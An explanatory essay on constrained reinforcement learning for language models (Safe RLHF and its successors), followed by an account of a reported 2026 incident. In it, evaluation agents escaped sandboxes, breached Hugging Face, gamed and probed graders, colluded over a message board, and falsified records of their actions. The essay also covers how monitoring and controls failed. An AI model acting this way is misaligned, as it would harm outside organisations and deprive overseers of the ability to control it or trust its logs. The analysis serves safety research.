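In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied a cost limit directly to a language model, and believed they were the first to do so. Their method also addressed the problem of combining constraints with costs learned from people's preferences, which OpenAI had left open in 2019.

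In ordinary *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to earn a high score from the reward model. A single choice mixes helpfulness with harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so the person judging them has to decide how much each quality counts. Dai and colleagues separate the two in four steps:

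1. *Judging.* Crowdworkers mark an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. *Reward model.* A network R(x, y) learns to score how helpful answer y is to question x. Its predicted probability that people find y₁ more helpful than y₂ is σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A lead of one point means a probability of 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%.
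3. *Cost model.* A second network C(x, y) learns from the harm rankings in the same way. It also learns from the safety marks, which fix its zero point, so that harmful answers score above 0 and harmless ones below.
4. *Training.* The language model learns from R − λC, and the Lagrangian method adjusts the multiplier λ as it does for robots.

Dai and colleagues first state the requirement that every answer should have a cost of at most 0. They consider this difficult to guarantee by reinforcement learning, so they limit the average instead:

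maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

(They write the limit with the opposite sign.) Harmless answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones in this average, which can't happen with the costs in Safety Gym. For example, nine answers at −2 and one at +15 average −0.3, so a model could give a seriously harmful answer one time in ten and still satisfy a limit of 0.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to questions that include images, and updates the multiplier by

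ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ

where J is the average cost relative to the limit and α is a step size. λ therefore never reaches zero, and it changes faster when it is already large. With α = 0.1 and J = 1, a λ of 1 grows by about 11% in one update, and a λ of 4 by about 49%.

### What the method achieved in 2023

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and repeated the whole procedure three times. From the second round on, they also attacked the model with questions designed to provoke harmful answers, and added those that worked to the training set. On the evaluation questions, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. On the usual Elo scale, the final model's gains in human ratings imply that people would prefer its answers to the original's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

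To test the argument against fixed penalties, Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The lowest two and the highest three improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than the adjusted multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

Crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%). But the limit applies to the cost model's scores, and in the third round that model incorrectly classified about one answer in seven as safe or harmful.

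These results are now mainly of historical interest because Alpaca was far weaker than current models and the method handled only single answers. A harmful answer usually does damage only if someone acts on it, but an agent's command takes effect immediately, and its consequences may appear a hundred commands later.

### Later methods and the use of tools

Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its cost limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with one that should hold with a specified high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model generates text. The same paper describes two other successors to Safe RLHF, SafeDPO, which replaces the reinforcement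 learning stage with supervised learning, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats each word choice as an action in a constrained Markov decision process, so the cost can build up over a long text. This is closer to what an agent does, although words are still the only actions.

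Other researchers have put limits on agents that use tools over many steps. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* gives an agent a fixed budget and sets a price for each tool. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) limits a web agent's requests, waiting time and failures. The paper argues that most earlier methods don't suit such agents because they handle only one kind of cost over short tasks.

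Both methods limit expense rather than harm, and expense is much easier to measure. Software can count requests and add up prices exactly, but it can't count the deletions an owner would have forbidden without information about what the owner wanted.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers meant to keep their commands from affecting anything outside.

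OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents escaped their sandboxes and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and some private data. No person had told them to do this.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated independently and without payment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended them to work alone. About 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is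 publicly available. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. They warn that it made errors and that they can't rule out deception.

The two accounts differ on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a main reason for it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the correct flag, but their recorded reasoning (the text a model writes before it acts) shows that they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how a flag was obtained, so the attack could not have improved their results.

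If Wijk and colleagues are right, a cost function that penalized copied answers would not have addressed the main purpose of the attack, even though it would have seemed a sensible precaution against cheating.

### Behaviour that training had rewarded

Evaluations test a policy that training has already shaped, so OpenAI also searched its training records. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which made such behaviour more likely. In another, an agent had to set a particular time on a test website's post, but the site had no control for this. The agent changed the time by going beyond its intended tools and was also rewarded. Both graders evidently scored the result without penalising how the agent achieved it.

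According to OpenAI's technical report, this kind of probing increased during one training run that contributed to the internal model. An increase during training is consistent with reward having taught the behaviour, although the company says only that this may have contributed to what happened in July.

The agents also had no good way to stop on the hardest tasks. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. In July, OpenAI also said that earlier models had stopped when they met a barrier, while a newer one often kept trying.

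Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On an impossible task, a cheating attempt that succeeds one time in fifty has an expected reward of 0.02, while stopping earns 0. The designer could give 0.3 for stopping safely, but the agent would then also give up on a task it could solve honestly one time in four. Rewarding a stop only on impossible tasks avoids this, but the designer must then know which tasks are impossible.

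Nobody seems to know exactly how many of ExploitGym's target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. ExploitGym's creators estimated 30–40%, well above the 22% that no model had solved. Both figures may be right, since OpenAI's scorer accepted a flag obtained by any route, so models could have solved some of these tasks through a different weakness.

OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that check how an agent completed a task and reward it for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These graders change the reward, so choosing its weights is still difficult. The company is also setting thresholds for how severe misbehaviour can get before staff must intervene in a training run. Such a threshold resembles a cost limit, but it determines whether training continues rather than what the agent learns.

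### What the agents could tell about their scope

OpenAI's instructions did restrict the agents' scope. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the intended weakness in its target program and would fail if it used another approach.

Many agents also recognised that they had gone too far. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", but continued because the attack might lead to a solution. Some refused to take part, and one called the attack clearly unethical. But of 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, over 90% soon joined it. Household agents in the safety benchmarks also recognised hazards but went ahead. Clearer rules help agents that misunderstand their task, but many of these agents already knew they were doing something they shouldn't.

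The incident did expose one gap in the definition of scope. It did not specify who could change the scope. An agent held off running unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents on some tasks, and now wants to train them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

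The boundary is also hard to draw during training because, as OpenAI notes, an unexpected shortcut is sometimes exactly what a user wants. A programmer would be pleased if an agent found an existing library that halved the work, but not if the agent had taken someone else's library without permission.

Some harms were not security breaches in the usual sense. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company found its agents posting on other organisations' websites, which it calls "agent spam". The posts may alter information there and leave someone to clean up. A cost function that counted only intrusions would assign these posts a cost of zero.

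### Safeguards that were missing or slow

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the evaluation to measure what the models could do. In later tests, the standard instructions and surrounding software of its public products made the models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. The same policy can therefore behave very differently with different instructions and software around it. OpenAI calls the test result preliminary, and it doesn't show that the protection would last through days of work on an impossible task.

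OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. An alert helps only if people act on it. In late May, a team had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

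After the July incident, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research-cluster runs that could execute code. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had also paused some training for two weeks, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. Pausing prevents further accidents while engineers repair the sandbox, but it doesn't change the behavior a model has already learned.

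On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run again reached the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the access to a configuration error. This time the agent was still learning, so the incident was a failure of safe exploration, and it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports an allegation that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. If so, detection worked but the response was slow, a delay that a robot's safety filter can avoid because it doesn't have to wait for a person.

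OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that reinforcement learning resumed on October 1, with internet access barred for frontier training. Without internet access, an agent can do less harm while learning, but it also gets less practice with the live websites it may later have to use. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research still found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems after the overhaul.

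### Incidents that came to light months later

A cost limit is useful only if someone detects the costs. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had rated two newly disclosed incidents as critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A λ updated from the incidents known in July would have been too low, even if the update rule worked well.

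Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, arguing that the Hugging Face incident "was entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control over its agents but had publicly reported only 27. No court has tested these claims, and not all of the more than 80 cases were successful attacks. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says that all large developers face such risks.

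OpenAI has also announced a pilot programme that gives four outside organisations access to experimental models, their earlier versions and training data. This could help to explain how the behaviour arose in training, a question that Wijk and colleagues had to leave out of their investigation. But one of the four, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

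### Where the comparison with robots fails

Stopping is usually safer for a software agent than for a robot. A robot carrying hot tea can spill it on someone if it halts suddenly, while a software agent can normally stop between commands without hurting anyone, unless it is partway through a task such as moving a database. Designers can also restrict a software agent to a short list of permitted systems, but they can't restrict a home robot to a list of permitted objects in the same way, because it may bump into anything in the room.

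Resetting a sandbox undoes only the changes made inside it. Engineers can't restore another company's server without that company's help, and nobody can take back data once someone has copied it.

The training methods for robots also assume that one episode doesn't affect the next. In July, one agent's discovery helped hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The 3,000 clean trips would certify a careful robot only if the trips were independent. Thousands of clean runs by isolated agents would be weak evidence of what the agents would do once they could share notes.

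A limit on the average rate of violations would not have revealed the danger either. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 4% of them, so the evaluation would have satisfied a limit that allowed 5% of agents to break their isolation.

The most serious difference is that a language-model agent may be able to interfere with the measurement of its own costs, whereas a robot arm can't edit the record of its collisions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some records of their actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, apparently as small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. If an agent altered those logs, the measured cost would fall while the harm continued, and a Lagrangian method would lower λ in response.
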